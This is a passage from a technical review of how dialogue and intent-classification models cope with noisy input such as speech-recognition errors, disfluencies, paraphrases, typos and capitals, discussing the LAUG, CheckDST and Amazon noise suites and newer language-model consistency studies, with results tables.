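These approval rates are high, but the annotators' standards varied by generator. For paraphrases and disfluencies, they checked that the meaning was unchanged. For word perturbation, a slot value could change as long as the slot itself did not. For speech, they judged whether the transcript sounded like the original, whatever it meant. The 95.1% for speech is therefore evidence that the recogniser's errors were plausible mishearings, but not that a person could still work out what the user wanted.

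A sentence can be reasonable even if people rarely write it. Almost all of the word perturbations passed the check, but few people would type "in arrive should Cambridge".

### What the noise costs

Liu and colleagues trained five models on clean MultiWOZ data and tested them on the original sentences and the four noisy versions. The toolkit's public repository, thu-coai's *LAUG*, lists 1,000 dialogues in each test set.

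Three of the models are classifiers, which choose the domain and intent from a list and then tag the words that form slot values. MILU is a recurrent neural network without pre-training, while BERT and ToD-BERT, a version of BERT trained further on task dialogues, are pre-trained. The other two models, CopyNet and GPT-2, are generators, which write out the dialogue act as text. Of these two, only GPT-2 is pre-trained. The scores are F1, averaged over five runs.

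| Model | Original | Word perturbation | Paraphrasing | Speech recognition | Disfluency | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILU | 91.33 | 88.26 | 87.20 | 77.98 | 83.67 | 7.05 |
| BERT | 93.40 | 90.96 | 88.51 | 82.35 | 85.98 | 6.45 |
| ToD-BERT | 93.28 | 91.27 | 88.95 | 81.16 | 87.18 | 6.14 |
| CopyNet | 90.97 | 85.25 | 87.40 | 71.06 | 77.66 | 10.63 |
| GPT-2 | 91.53 | 85.35 | 88.23 | 80.74 | 84.33 | 6.87 |

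Speech recognition errors lower every model's score the most, and disfluency comes second. The number of altered words is a poor predictor of the drop. Paraphrasing changes 74% of the words but lowers BERT's score by only 4.9 points, while speech recognition errors change 14.5% and lower it by 11.1. One reason may be that SC-GPT learned to write from MultiWOZ sentences, so its paraphrases probably resemble the training data. Liu and colleagues later recorded real speakers and found that their wording was more varied than in the original data.

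The share of altered slot values doesn't explain the difference either, because word perturbation changes nearly as many values as speech recognition does but lowers BERT's score by only 2.4 points. The difference seems to come from the form of the new values. Word perturbation inserts properly written values, such as "06:54" or "Liverpool", while speech recognition produces strings such as "lester" and "thirteen forty five". Times in MultiWOZ are in digits, so part of the loss comes from a change of format rather than from mishearing, and a recogniser that wrote "13:45" would avoid that part of the loss.

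The Leicester request shows both problems. Given the transcript, only BERT matched the whole label. MILU found neither the departure nor the time, GPT-2 found the time but missed "lester", and CopyNet found "lester" but gave the destination as "cambridge forty".

Liu and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models outperform the others on both clean and noisy text. The pre-trained models do score higher, but their advantage in robustness varies. Among the generators, GPT-2 loses an average of 3.8 points less than CopyNet. Among the classifiers, BERT loses an average of only 0.6 points less than MILU, and it loses more than MILU on paraphrases. ToD-BERT's extra training on dialogues helps on three kinds of noise, but ToD-BERT loses about a point more than BERT on speech recognition.

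Liu and colleagues also conclude that classifiers are more robust than generators, but the evidence is mixed. Without pre-training, the classifier is clearly more robust, as MILU loses 13.4 points on speech recognition and the generator, CopyNet, loses 19.9. With pre-training, however, the generator GPT-2 loses less than the classifier BERT on three of the four MultiWOZ tests. GPT-2's average loss is larger only because of word perturbation, where it loses 6.2 points. CopyNet loses 5.7 points on that test, while the three classifiers lose between 2.0 and 3.1. This may be because a generator has to write out an unfamiliar value, whereas a classifier only has to mark it in the user's sentence.

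The models compare differently on Frames, a smaller collection of travel conversations with 137 in its test set. BERT loses less than GPT-2 there on all four kinds of noise. Average losses range from 6.0 points for BERT to 7.7 for CopyNet, with MILU and GPT-2 almost equal at 7.3. The gap between the two types of model is therefore much smaller than CopyNet's MultiWOZ results suggest.

The format of a model's output can change how robust it appears. The classifiers in the table first detect the domain and intent, then tag the slot values. Liu and colleagues also tried a single-step version, in which one tag contains everything, so a departure city gets the tag "Train-Inform-Depart". This version reduced MILU's average drop on noisy text from 7.05 to 2.61 points but increased BERT's from 6.45 to 8.61. However, single-step MILU scored lower than two-step MILU on both clean text (85.52 against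 91.33) and noisy text (82.91 against 84.28). Its drop was smaller mainly because its clean score was lower, so choosing between the two MILU versions by drop alone would select the worse one.

### Why a repair is harder than an "um"

Liu and colleagues removed one kind of disfluency at a time from the noisy test set to see which kinds lowered the models' performance. They used the same models as before, trained on clean text.

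| Removed from the test | BERT, F1 | Points regained | MILU, F1 | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.98 | – | 83.67 | – |
| Repairs | 91.05 | 5.07 | 89.47 | 5.80 |
| Filled pauses | 88.06 | 2.08 | 85.21 | 1.54 |
| Restarts | 86.22 | 0.24 | 84.03 | 0.36 |
| Repeats | 85.68 | −0.30 | 83.64 | −0.03 |
| All disfluencies | 93.40 | 7.42 | 91.33 | 7.66 |

Repairs account for 68% of BERT's loss and 76% of MILU's. Repeats don't lower either score, and removing them lowers both very slightly, probably by chance. The separate effects add up to 7.09 points for BERT and 7.67 for MILU, close to the total losses, so the four kinds of disfluency seem to affect the scores independently.

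By default, the released toolkit inserts a repair into at most 30% of sentences. If the test set used the same setting, a minority of its sentences caused most of the loss.

A filled pause adds a word that can't be a slot value. A model that ignores "um" still has one candidate for the destination, in roughly the usual position. Pauses still cause some errors, perhaps because they can separate a place name from the "to" or "from" that shows its role.

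A repair adds a second possible value for the model to choose from. In "should arrive in King's College, sorry, I mean Cambridge", the wrong value comes right after "arrive in", where clean training sentences would have the destination. The model has to recognise that "sorry, I mean" cancels the value before it, and typed requests probably contain few examples of this. BERT and GPT-2 gave King's College as the destination, and MILU gave "king". CopyNet left the destination out, but it also did so for the paraphrase, which contained no repair.

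The example also shows that LAUG's wrong values can be unrealistic. King's College is a Cambridge landmark, not a railway station, and a traveller is unlikely to name it by mistake when they mean the city. A model could have used basic information about trains to rule it out, but none of the four did.

This kind of mistake also lowers F1 more than an omission does. If a model omits the destination and gets the other two values right, its precision is 1 and its recall is 2/3, for an F1 of 0.8. If it outputs King's College instead, its precision also falls to 2/3, and so does its F1. The wrong destination may be worse for the user too, since the system can act on it without asking.

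Research on detecting disfluencies gives another reason. *Disfluency Detection using a Bidirectional LSTM* (2016) introduced the kind of network that LAUG uses to place pauses and repeats. It describes a disfluency as some abandoned words, an optional phrase such as "well" or "uh", and any words that replace the abandoned ones. The replacement is the same as the abandoned words in a repetition and different in a correction, while a restart has no replacement.

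A program can find a repetition by looking for matching words, but it can't find a correction that way. *LARD* (2022), which presents a method for generating artificial disfluencies, describes repetitions as the most common type and particularly easy to detect. *Giving Attention to the Unexpected* (2019) found that a detector had more trouble with rephrasings that contained content words, such as nouns and verbs, than with those that contained only function words, such as "the" and "to". The detector also made more errors on longer disfluencies. LAUG's repairs replace names, times and other slot values, so they are mostly content words.

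LAUG's restarts, on the other hand, are easier than many real ones. The program puts a stock phrase such as "I just" or "Well, you know" before a complete request. In Switchboard, a speaker may say "we would like" and then begin a different sentence. BERT's score fell by a quarter of a point when restarts were added, which shows that it can handle an opening phrase. This is weak evidence that it can handle users who start one request, drop it and make another.

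The repairs also contain a clue, because LAUG always inserts a correction phrase such as "sorry, I mean". *SpokenUS* (2026), which introduces a simulated user for spoken dialogues, uses a language model to write self-corrections in four patterns. In one, the user only pauses between the two values, as in "7pm... 8pm", so a system that had learned to look for a correction phrase would not find one.

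Repairs are also a concern for newer models that take speech as input. *VocalBench-DF* (2025), a benchmark for such models, includes questions in which the speaker asks for the capital of Italy and then changes the country to France. It describes these corrections as more likely to make a model answer the first question. *Mind the Pause* (2026) found that disfluencies in transcripts lowered the performance of instruction-tuned language models in question answering and translation, across several languages. This result covers disfluencies in general, so it doesn't show how much repairs contribute.

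Liu and colleagues also removed the five word edits one at a time, but none stood out as repairs did. For MILU, slot-value replacement lowered the score most, by 1.19 points, while the others lowered it by between 0.64 and 0.89. For BERT, each edit lowered the score by about half a point or less. The published differences for BERT are all 0.17 points larger than its published scores imply. This discrepancy is as large as the gaps between the edits, so ranking them would mean little.

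### Where the labels can still go wrong

Noise can change a sentence's meaning even if the program leaves the slot values alone. Suppose a user types, "I want to go from Leicester to Cambridge", and the program swaps "from" with the second "to". The sentence becomes "I want to go to Leicester from Cambridge." Both city names are intact, but the journey is reversed. The label still has Leicester as the departure, so a model that reads the new sentence correctly would lose points.

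Annotators rejected 3.0% of the labels for word perturbation, so wrong labels could explain a good part of BERT's 2.4-point drop on that test, although one wrong label doesn't necessarily make every value in the sentence wrong. Wrong labels can explain much less of BERT's 11.1-point drop on speech recognition, where annotators rejected 3.3% of the labels, or its 7.4-point drop on disfluency, where they rejected 0.8%.

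Speech recognition can change a value so that the program can't find it in the transcript. Liu and colleagues discard such values together with their labels. In one of their examples, the recogniser turned "for 3 people" into "free people". By the matching formula, "three" and "free" score 2 × 3 / 9 = 0.67, just below the threshold of 0.7. If the program compared only these two words, it would discard the party size. A model that correctly inferred a party of three would then score lower than one that produced no party size. Discarding values also removes some of the worst recognition errors from the test, so LAUG probably understates how much information a poor recogniser loses.

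Even when the program finds a misheard value, the resulting label can be correct for the test but useless for making a booking. BERT received full credit for extracting "lester" and "thirteen forty five", but a timetable database is unlikely to list a station called "lester". A working system would still have to match "lester" to a real station and convert the time to digits, and LAUG's F1 score doesn't measure either step.

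The generators can also copy mistakes already in the dataset. Crowd workers made the original MultiWOZ labels, and many were wrong. *MultiWOZ 2.1* (2019), a corrected edition, changed over 32% of the belief-state labels, affecting 40% of the turns. LAUG starts from a later edition, MultiWOZ 2.3, which further corrected the dialogue acts. Any error that remains can pass into all four noisy versions, because the paraphrases are generated from the label and the other generators keep or adapt it.

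*Know Thy Strengths* (2021), which introduces the CheckDST benchmark for dialogue state tracking, later reused LAUG's paraphrase and disfluency test sets but, because of inconsistencies, replaced their belief states with those of the official MultiWOZ 2.3. Liu and colleagues scored dialogue acts rather than belief states, so these inconsistencies don't necessarily affect the results above.

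## Does the most accurate model stay ahead when the input is noisy?

RADDLE and LAUG compare a model's average score on clean text with its average on noisy text. The two averages can be close even when noise changes many individual results, because a model may fail on some turns it got right on clean text and succeed on others it got wrong. In *Know Thy Strengths*, Cho, Sankar and colleagues designed CheckDST to compare the results turn by turn.

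### Scoring turns in pairs

Suppose a tracker gets the whole belief state right at 55 of 100 turns, and also at 55 of the 100 noisy versions. JGA is 55% both times, so the drop is zero. But the tracker may have got only 45 turns right in both versions:

| | Noisy version right | Noisy version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

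The noise changed the result at 20 turns, 10 in each direction. Consistent JGA (cJGA) counts only the turns that are right in both versions, so it is 45% here. For n pairs of turns,

cJGA = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(zᵢ) = f(z̃ᵢ) = 1].

Here zᵢ is an original turn, with the conversation so far and the correct belief state, and z̃ᵢ is its noisy version. The function f gives a turn's ordinary JGA score, 1 or 0, and 1[…] is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds. The noisy version has its own correct answer, so the formula works for invariance and directional tests.

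A noisy version can be easier than the original, for example when a paraphrase states a request more plainly. Cho and colleagues give this as their reason for using cJGA. A drop in the average score is a good measure of robustness only if the noisy turns are harder.

They also prove an upper limit. If JGA′ is the score on the noisy versions, then

cJGA ≤ min{JGA, JGA′, 1 − |JGA − JGA′|}.

The first two terms are upper limits on cJGA because a turn that is right in both versions is right in each. The third is also an upper limit, because the two scores can't differ by more than the share of turns whose result changed, and none of those turns counts towards cJGA. But the third term never lowers the overall limit. If JGA is the larger score, 1 − (JGA − JGA′) equals JGA′ + (1 − JGA), which is at least JGA′. The overall limit is therefore the lower of the two scores. The paper's appendix gives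 a limit of 75% for a tracker that scores 80% on clean text and 60% on noisy text, but its formula gives 60%.

Two sets of 55 turns out of 100 must share at least 10 turns, so based on the two averages alone, cJGA in the example could have been anywhere from 10% to 55%.

### Copying a value or writing it out

Cho and colleagues tested five trackers on MultiWOZ 2.3. Two of them, TripPy and ConvBERT-DG, copy spans (stretches of words) from the conversation. For every slot in every domain, a classifier predicts whether there is a value and where to find it. Given "I would like to leave from Cambridge", TripPy should detect a value for the train's departure slot and mark the seventh word as both its start and its end. It can also copy from the system's last utterance or from its own previous belief state. If the conversation doesn't contain the value word for word, TripPy chooses one from a fixed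 list. ConvBERT-DG is TripPy with a version of BERT further trained on more than 70 million conversations.

The other three, BART-DST, SOLOIST and MUPPET-DST, are built on a language model called BART. They take the whole conversation as input and generate the belief state one token at a time, as in "train departure cambridge". SOLOIST used GPT-2 in RADDLE but uses BART here. MUPPET-DST had extra training on dozens of other language tasks.

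Unlike a span copier, a generator can write any string, so it can misspell a name from the input or produce one that isn't there, such as a name it memorised in training.

### The order changes with the kind of noise

Cho and colleagues tested trackers on LAUG's paraphrases and disfluencies, and also on unseen entities. They created these by scrambling the letters of names in both the conversation and the correct answer, so "Cambridge" became "mbadgceir". They trained each tracker five times and reported the median score.

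| Tracker | Method | JGA, clean text | cJGA, paraphrases | cJGA, disfluencies | cJGA, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripPy | Copies spans | 62.3 | 36.2 | 27.7 | 16.5 |
| ConvBERT-DG | Copies spans | 62.0 | 35.9 | 29.5 | 16.2 |
| BART-DST | Generates | 52.5 | 43.0 | 36.5 | 9.8 |
| SOLOIST | Generates | 54.8 | 44.5 | 38.5 | 10.7 |
| MUPPET-DST | Generates | 54.9 | 45.4 | 39.1 | 7.8 |

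TripPy leads MUPPET-DST by 7.4 points on clean text but trails it by 9.2 on paraphrases and 11.4 on disfluencies. TripPy leads again on scrambled names, by 8.7 points. These results don't depend on which span copier and which generator are compared. The weakest generator beats the best span copier by about 7 points on both paraphrases and disfluencies, and both span copiers beat every generator on scrambled names.

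Extra training made less difference than the type of tracker. Training on 70 million conversations raised ConvBERT-DG's score on disfluencies 1.8 points above TripPy's but made no significant difference elsewhere. Training on extra tasks helped MUPPET-DST with paraphrases and disfluencies, but it scored lower than plain BART-DST on scrambled names.

The comparison doesn't prove that copying itself makes a tracker weak on paraphrases, because the two groups also use different language models and read different amounts of the conversation. Cho and colleagues found the span copiers' weakness surprising and did not isolate its cause. It may arise because TripPy relies on its previous belief state, so a value it misses stays missing unless someone repeats it. A generator rereads the user's sentence at every later turn, so it could still find the value.

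The same design seems to help TripPy on clean text. In some turns the tracker must work out a reference, such as when a user wants a train "on the same day as the restaurant booking". TripPy's JGA on these turns was 37.0%, compared with 25.5% to 30.4% for the generators. Cho and colleagues attribute this to TripPy reading a shorter text, since its belief state already summarises the earlier conversation.

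Part of TripPy's lead on clean text also depends on how Cho and colleagues prepared and scored the trackers. TripPy's code includes a list of corrections for typos in the training data, because a tracker that copies words would otherwise copy the typos too. The researchers kept this list, although they say it gives the span copiers an unfair advantage on test sets with similar names. They also required the generators to record when a user had no preference, as the span copiers do. Without this requirement, the generators would have scored more than 5% higher.

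### Scrambled names and invented ones

Scrambled names are an extreme form of unseen name. A language model has probably seen a real place name like "Penzance" in pre-training, and the spelling looks like English, but neither is true of "mbadgceir". Cho and colleagues could have taken realistic names from another dialogue dataset, but some of the models had already trained on it, so scrambling was fairer to the others. The scores mostly measure how well a tracker copies an arbitrary string, and they probably exaggerate its difficulty with real places.

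CheckDST also includes a factuality score, the share of the names in a tracker's output that occur in the conversation. If a user asks to leave from London and the tracker records Cambridge, a name from the training data, it has hallucinated the value. The two span copiers scored 100% on both original and scrambled names. The generators scored about 95% on the original conversations, but with scrambled names SOLOIST fell to 81.1%, BART-DST to 75.4% and MUPPET-DST to 68.4%.

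Factuality counts a slightly miscopied name and a real but wrong station as the same error, although the second is more likely to lead to a wrong booking. It also doesn't measure whether the model chose the right name, so TripPy scored 100% even though its cJGA on scrambled names was 16.5%.

### When to stop training

Researchers usually save copies of a model (checkpoints) during training and keep the one that scores best on a validation set. Cho and colleagues tested checkpoints saved from a quarter of an epoch to ten epochs into training (an epoch is one pass through the training data). For both TripPy and BART-DST, JGA kept rising after the second epoch, but most of the robustness scores levelled off or fell.

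For each model, they examined 100 predictions on scrambled names that an earlier checkpoint had got right and the final one had got wrong. In more than 80% of these cases, the final span copiers had recorded no value. One span copier had correctly found a restaurant called "osdi jkal" after one epoch, but its final version predicted that the user hadn't named a restaurant. About 60% of the generators' errors were also empty values, and the rest were wrong values. BART-DST, for example, first wrote "osdi jkal" correctly and later wrote "osjkal".

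MultiWOZ's validation conversations closely resemble its training data, so choosing a tracker by validation score favors one that relies on familiar names. Stopping training earlier would trade some accuracy on clean text for robustness. A developer who expects users to mention new places could instead add some to the validation set, which would at least make the trade-off visible.

### A measure that mixes accuracy with consistency

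A low cJGA can mean that a tracker changes its answers or that it was often wrong to begin with. Suppose one tracker is right on the same 40% of turns in both versions, while another is right on 80% of turns in the original but on only 50% of all turns in both versions. The second has the higher cJGA, even though noise never affects the first. Dividing cJGA by the original JGA separates the two cases by giving the share of originally correct turns that stay correct, which is 1 for the first tracker and 0.63 for the second.

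Cho and colleagues don't report this ratio, but dividing their median scores gives these approximate values:

| Tracker | Paraphrases | Disfluencies | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| TripPy | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| ConvBERT-DG | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| BART-DST | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| SOLOIST | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| MUPPET-DST | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

The ratio can make a less accurate tracker look better than it is, since the turns it gets right on clean text are probably the easier ones. This can't explain why the generators do better on paraphrases, because MUPPET-DST also gets a larger share of all turns right in both versions, 45.4% compared with TripPy's 36.2%.

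Subtracting cJGA from JGA gives the turns a tracker lost to paraphrases, which is 26.1% of all turns for TripPy and 9.5% for MUPPET-DST. The number of turns gained is unknown because neither cJGA nor the ratio shows it, and Cho and colleagues' comparison of the five trackers doesn't report JGA on the noisy versions. The results show that the best tracker on clean text isn't the best on every kind of noise, but not how often an ordinary comparison of averages would have missed this.

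*RoParQ* (2025), a benchmark of reworded multiple-choice questions, instead scores consistency separately from accuracy. It takes the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three wordings of each question, averages this over all questions, and reports the negative base-2 logarithm, so halving the average standard deviation adds one point. A model that gets every wording wrong counts as perfectly consistent, because its accuracy doesn't vary.

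### Accuracy and consistency in newer language models

Recent studies of general-purpose language models have used similar measures, mostly on single questions or instructions rather than whole dialogues. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual questions and mathematics problems, each worded in several ways. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. Human annotators then checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two wordings had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases.

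On one set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 79.2% on the original wording and the same when each problem was scored by its most common result across the wordings. Yet the two results differed for 9.7% of the problems, so about 4.9% must have changed from right to wrong and about 4.9% from wrong to right. The 100-turn example shows the same pattern.

The most striking figure in Faghih and colleagues is weaker evidence. For Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, the grade changed on 23.1% of one set of factual questions while accuracy stayed at 16.9%. They attribute such cases to gains and losses in correct answers that cancel out. But they graded factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a switch from a wrong answer to no answer also counts as a change. On another set, an even smaller Qwen model had 0% accuracy and its grade still changed on 9.1% of the questions, so none of those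 changes can have involved a correct answer.

Faghih and colleagues also measured how often a model was right on every wording, which extends cJGA from two versions to many. Models with higher ordinary accuracy generally scored higher on this measure too, and the gap between the two scores tended to narrow for the strongest models. The newest models they tested, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, date from 2025.

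In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a similar measure on 46 models. Their tasks have requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum of 400 words for a blog post. Each of the 541 tasks has ten prompts: the original, three rephrasings, three with an extra requirement and three with a changed requirement or task. A model passes a task only if it succeeds on all ten prompts.

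| Model | Original prompt | Original and three rephrasings | All ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 71.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3 | 77.8 | 61.6 |

The most accurate model stayed ahead here. GPT-5 ranked first among the proprietary models, and Llama-3.3-70B among the open ones, on both the original prompts and all ten. The order changed more lower down, with Gemma-3-27B rising from 17th to 7th among the open models.

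Scores on all ten prompts are lower partly because a model has more chances to fail. If GPT-5's failures were independent, a success rate of 95.9% per prompt would give it an 85% chance of succeeding on all four prompts and a 66% chance on all ten. Its actual scores are higher, so its failures tend to occur on the same tasks. Most models also handled rephrasings better than extra or changed requirements, so the ten-prompt score measures more than sensitivity to wording.

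Models with equal accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 98.9% accuracy for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, but GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of 350 groups of related questions and GPT-5.4-mini on 60.3%. Turning on the smaller model's reasoning mode raised its consistency to 85.4%. The questions use double negatives and other logical changes, which are probably harder than the paraphrases a customer would type. Much of the inconsistency came from questions about quantifiers. Without them, GPT-5.4 in reasoning mode reached 97.7% consistency.

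*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to be more consistent among larger models (a correlation of 0.79) but less consistent among smaller ones (−0.51). The paper counts repeating the same wrong answer as consistent, which may partly explain the negative correlation. Faghih and colleagues report that rewording the questions in that study lowered scores but left the ranking of models largely unchanged. For current models, a large lead in accuracy is therefore reasonable evidence of a lead on reworded input, but a small lead or a tie is not.

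Some recent benchmarks still use averages. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's accuracy on paraphrased instructions by its accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1. The tracker that scored 55% twice would get a 1, despite the 20 changed turns. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) subtracts the noisy average from the clean one, which would give the same tracker a drop of zero.

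Counting pairs has its own problem, because these models can give different results even when the wording stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, using the setting meant to minimise randomness where the model allowed it, and models still often solved a task in some runs and failed it in others. A model that succeeds on one wording and fails on another may therefore have failed by chance. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) scores repeated runs of the same instruction separately from reworded ones, so one can estimate how many of the changes in result come from the wording.

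## Which typing habits cause the most errors?

RADDLE combines several typing habits in one test set, so SOLOIST's 30-point loss on typos doesn't show which habit caused the errors. For example, the typo version of the college question, "Plz tell me addr and postcode of that college", contains two abbreviations and no misspelt words. At Amazon, Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021) tested seven kinds of noise separately in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*. They chose kinds that were common in traffic to a live dialogue service.

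### Seven noisy versions of two datasets

The suite alters test sentences from ATIS and SNIPS, the two standard tests of intent and slot labelling.

| Noise | The user's sentence | Made by | ATIS utterances | SNIPS utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | book a flight from San Jose to NYC | – | 893 | 700 |
| Abbreviations | book a flight from San Jose 2 NYC | People | 99 | 98 |
| Capitals | BOOK A FLIGHT FROM SAN JOSE TO NYC | Program | 893 | 700 |
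| Misspellings | book a flite from San Jose to NYC | Program | 893 | 700 |
| Word forms | start booking a flight from San Jose to NYC | People | 115 | 101 |
| Paraphrases | can you book me a flight from San Jose to NYC | People | 217 | 197 |
| Punctuation | book a flight from San Jose to NYC. | People | 243 | – |
| Synonyms | reserve a flight from San Jose to NYC | People | 225 | 201 |

For the sets written by people, Sengupta and colleagues gave trained annotators about 200 utterances from each dataset. The annotators could change only the carrier phrase (the words around the slot values). They skipped utterances they couldn't alter plausibly, so only about 100 abbreviated utterances remain per dataset. SNIPS has no punctuation set because its sentences already contain punctuation.

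Misspelling words on purpose is an unnatural task for people, so a program replaced 15% of the words with misspellings from a public list of real mistakes. An average ATIS utterance has 11.3 words, so about 1.7 would be misspelt.

Specialists at Amazon then reviewed a quarter of each human-written set. At least 95% of the sample had to be realistic and typical of its kind of noise. For abbreviations, a quarter is about 25 utterances, so no more than one could fail. The standard did not cover whether the original intent label still fit the new sentence.

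### Intents and slots fail on different noise

Sengupta and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the clean training data to predict intents and slots together. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Noise | ATIS, intent accuracy | ATIS, slot F1 | SNIPS, intent accuracy | SNIPS, slot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 97.9 | 94.5 | 98.3 | 97.0 |
| Abbreviations | 85.5 | 78.0 | 97.6 | 88.1 |
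| Capitals | 72.2 | 22.7 | 23.3 | 5.0 |
| Misspellings | 97.4 | 86.5 | 98.7 | 91.2 |
| Word forms | 97.4 | 94.7 | 98.0 | 96.5 |
| Paraphrases | 77.8 | 89.8 | 98.5 | 94.9 |
| Punctuation | 98.9 | 87.8 | – | – |
| Synonyms | 76.8 | 91.0 | 98.5 | 96.3 |

Compared with clean versions of the same utterances, synonyms lowered intent accuracy on ATIS by 19.8 points, paraphrases by 18.6 and abbreviations by 12.3. Abbreviations lowered slot scores by 16.5 points, misspellings and punctuation by 8.6 each, and paraphrases and synonyms by about 3. The noisy sets contain different utterances, so the clean scores in the table are averages over the clean versions of those sets. A single utterance in the abbreviation set changes intent accuracy by a whole point, so small differences on that set mean little.

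BERT seems to identify the intent from a few words in the carrier phrase. In the ATIS training data, "flight" is associated with requests for flights and "plane" with questions about aircraft. When an annotator replaced "flight" with "plane", BERT switched from the flight intent to the aircraft intent. Some of these errors may be due to the labels, since a sentence about planes could express either intent. The small loss on slots is partly a result of the test design, because annotators weren't allowed to change the slot values.

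Synonyms and paraphrases barely affected BERT on SNIPS. Sengupta and colleagues suspect that BERT had overfitted to the narrow wording of ATIS, whose carrier phrases contain only 430 different words, compared with 842 in SNIPS. SNIPS also has only seven intents, while the ATIS test set has 20, several of them about air travel.

The effect of abbreviations also differs by dataset. Those in ATIS are often specific to travel, such as "tix" for "tickets", while those in SNIPS are more general, such as "@" for "at", so BERT had probably seen them in pre-training. Abbreviations can lower slot scores even when the slot value is intact. In "San Jose 2 NYC", for example, "2" replaces the "to" that marks NYC as the destination.

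### What a model receives when a word is misspelt

Before BERT reads a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into pieces, known as subwords, from a fixed list. BERT has a learned vector for each piece. The tokeniser takes the longest piece on the list that matches the start of a word, then does the same with the rest of the word. Common words are on the list whole, but misspelt ones usually aren't, so the tokeniser splits them into smaller pieces.

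| Typed | Pieces that BERT receives |
|---|---|
| what | what |
| wat | wa + t |
| would | would |
| WOULD | W + O + U + LD |

BERT splits the misspelling "wat" into two fragments instead of reading the familiar piece "what". This rarely hides the intent, because "wat flights leave on Sunday" still contains "flights". Sengupta and colleagues found that misspellings lowered intent accuracy by at most 0.2 points in one experiment, but by 1.5 points on ATIS in another.

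Slot labelling assigns a label to every word, including misspelt ones. Most of the misspellings were in the words around the slot values, but some were in the values themselves, which raised the number of different values in the ATIS test set from 288 to 350. BERT had more trouble with misspelt times of day, such as "nite" for "night", than with misspelt days of the week, such as "suntday".

Punctuation also affects slots much more than intents. In "to Pittsburgh .", BERT labelled the full stop as a city name, and in "from Columbus, Ohio to" it missed both places. The first error matters less in practice because a booking system could easily remove a stray full stop.

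### Why capitals do so much damage

When the input contained capitals, BERT predicted intents little better than guessing would. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) reports that 70.8% of the ATIS test utterances ask for flights, so always answering "flight" would score close to BERT's 72.2%. On SNIPS, BERT scored 23.3%, and choosing at random among the seven intents would score about 14%.

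The whole loss depends on using a case-sensitive model. Sengupta and colleagues used the cased version of BERT, which treats "would" and "WOULD" as different strings. The uncased version, which they didn't test, converts all text to lower case first, so it would receive the same input from both versions of a sentence and lose nothing.

Lower-case training text explains less of the result, because BERT did even worse on SNIPS, which has ordinary capitals, than on ATIS, where the training data are mostly in lower case. Both datasets contain few words written entirely in capitals. When Sengupta and colleagues capitalised half of the training words, slot F1 on the capitals test rose to 94.9 on ATIS and 90.2 on SNIPS.

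Capitals also account for most of the suite's headline average losses of 13.5 points for intents and 18.9 for slots. If capitals are excluded, the scores in the results table fall by an average of only about 5 points for each.

### Typos in requests to newer models

BERT learned the intents from labeled examples. Developers can now give a general language model a list of intents and ask it to choose one, with no examples at all. Ganesh and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models in this way, none with more than 9 billion parameters. The task was conversational but had only one turn: the models had to classify 500 requests to a voice assistant from a dataset called MASSIVE, which has 60 intents. These are three of the results:

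| Model | Accuracy, clean | Points lost to typos |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8 | 25.9 |

Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored highest of all the models on clean input, but with typos it scored about 60, a point below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ganesh and colleagues made only one random set of typos and don't give the typo rate, so the exact losses are uncertain. The DeepSeek model may also have lost points because answers were limited to 20 tokens, since a smaller version used up its tokens on reasoning before naming an intent.

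Typos lowered scores more than the other three changes that Ganesh and colleagues tried. Among the 28 models with reasonable scores on clean input, swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by an average of 2.2 points, and removing punctuation made almost no difference. Lower-casing had no effect, but Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, describes MASSIVE as already being in lower case, so there was nothing to change.

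Brom used MASSIVE to test two models that assign a probability to each option instead of writing an answer. When 10% of the words in English requests had keyboard typos, Jev 1.13's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 94.7%. The accuracy of Laya's multilingual version fell from 81.6% to 75.2%, but only from 97.3% to 94.9% after fine-tuning on the task. Training on the task may help explain why misspellings barely changed BERT's intent accuracy on ATIS. ATIS utterances are also longer than those in MASSIVE, so a typo is less likely to hit the one word that reveals the intent.

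A loss of one or two points can still matter if a system acts on its own whenever its confidence is high enough. Brom used clean text to set confidence thresholds above which at least 95% of decisions should be correct. On English requests with swapped words, no punctuation and typos in 10% of the words, Jev missed that target at 75% of the thresholds.

Real misspellings also have a modest effect on average. For *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) collected spelling mistakes in six languages from Wikipedia's edit history. They tested nine models with up to 13 billion parameters on three tasks, including intent classification. Averaged over tasks and languages, the models lost between 2.3 and 4.3 points.

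### Typos that follow the keyboard

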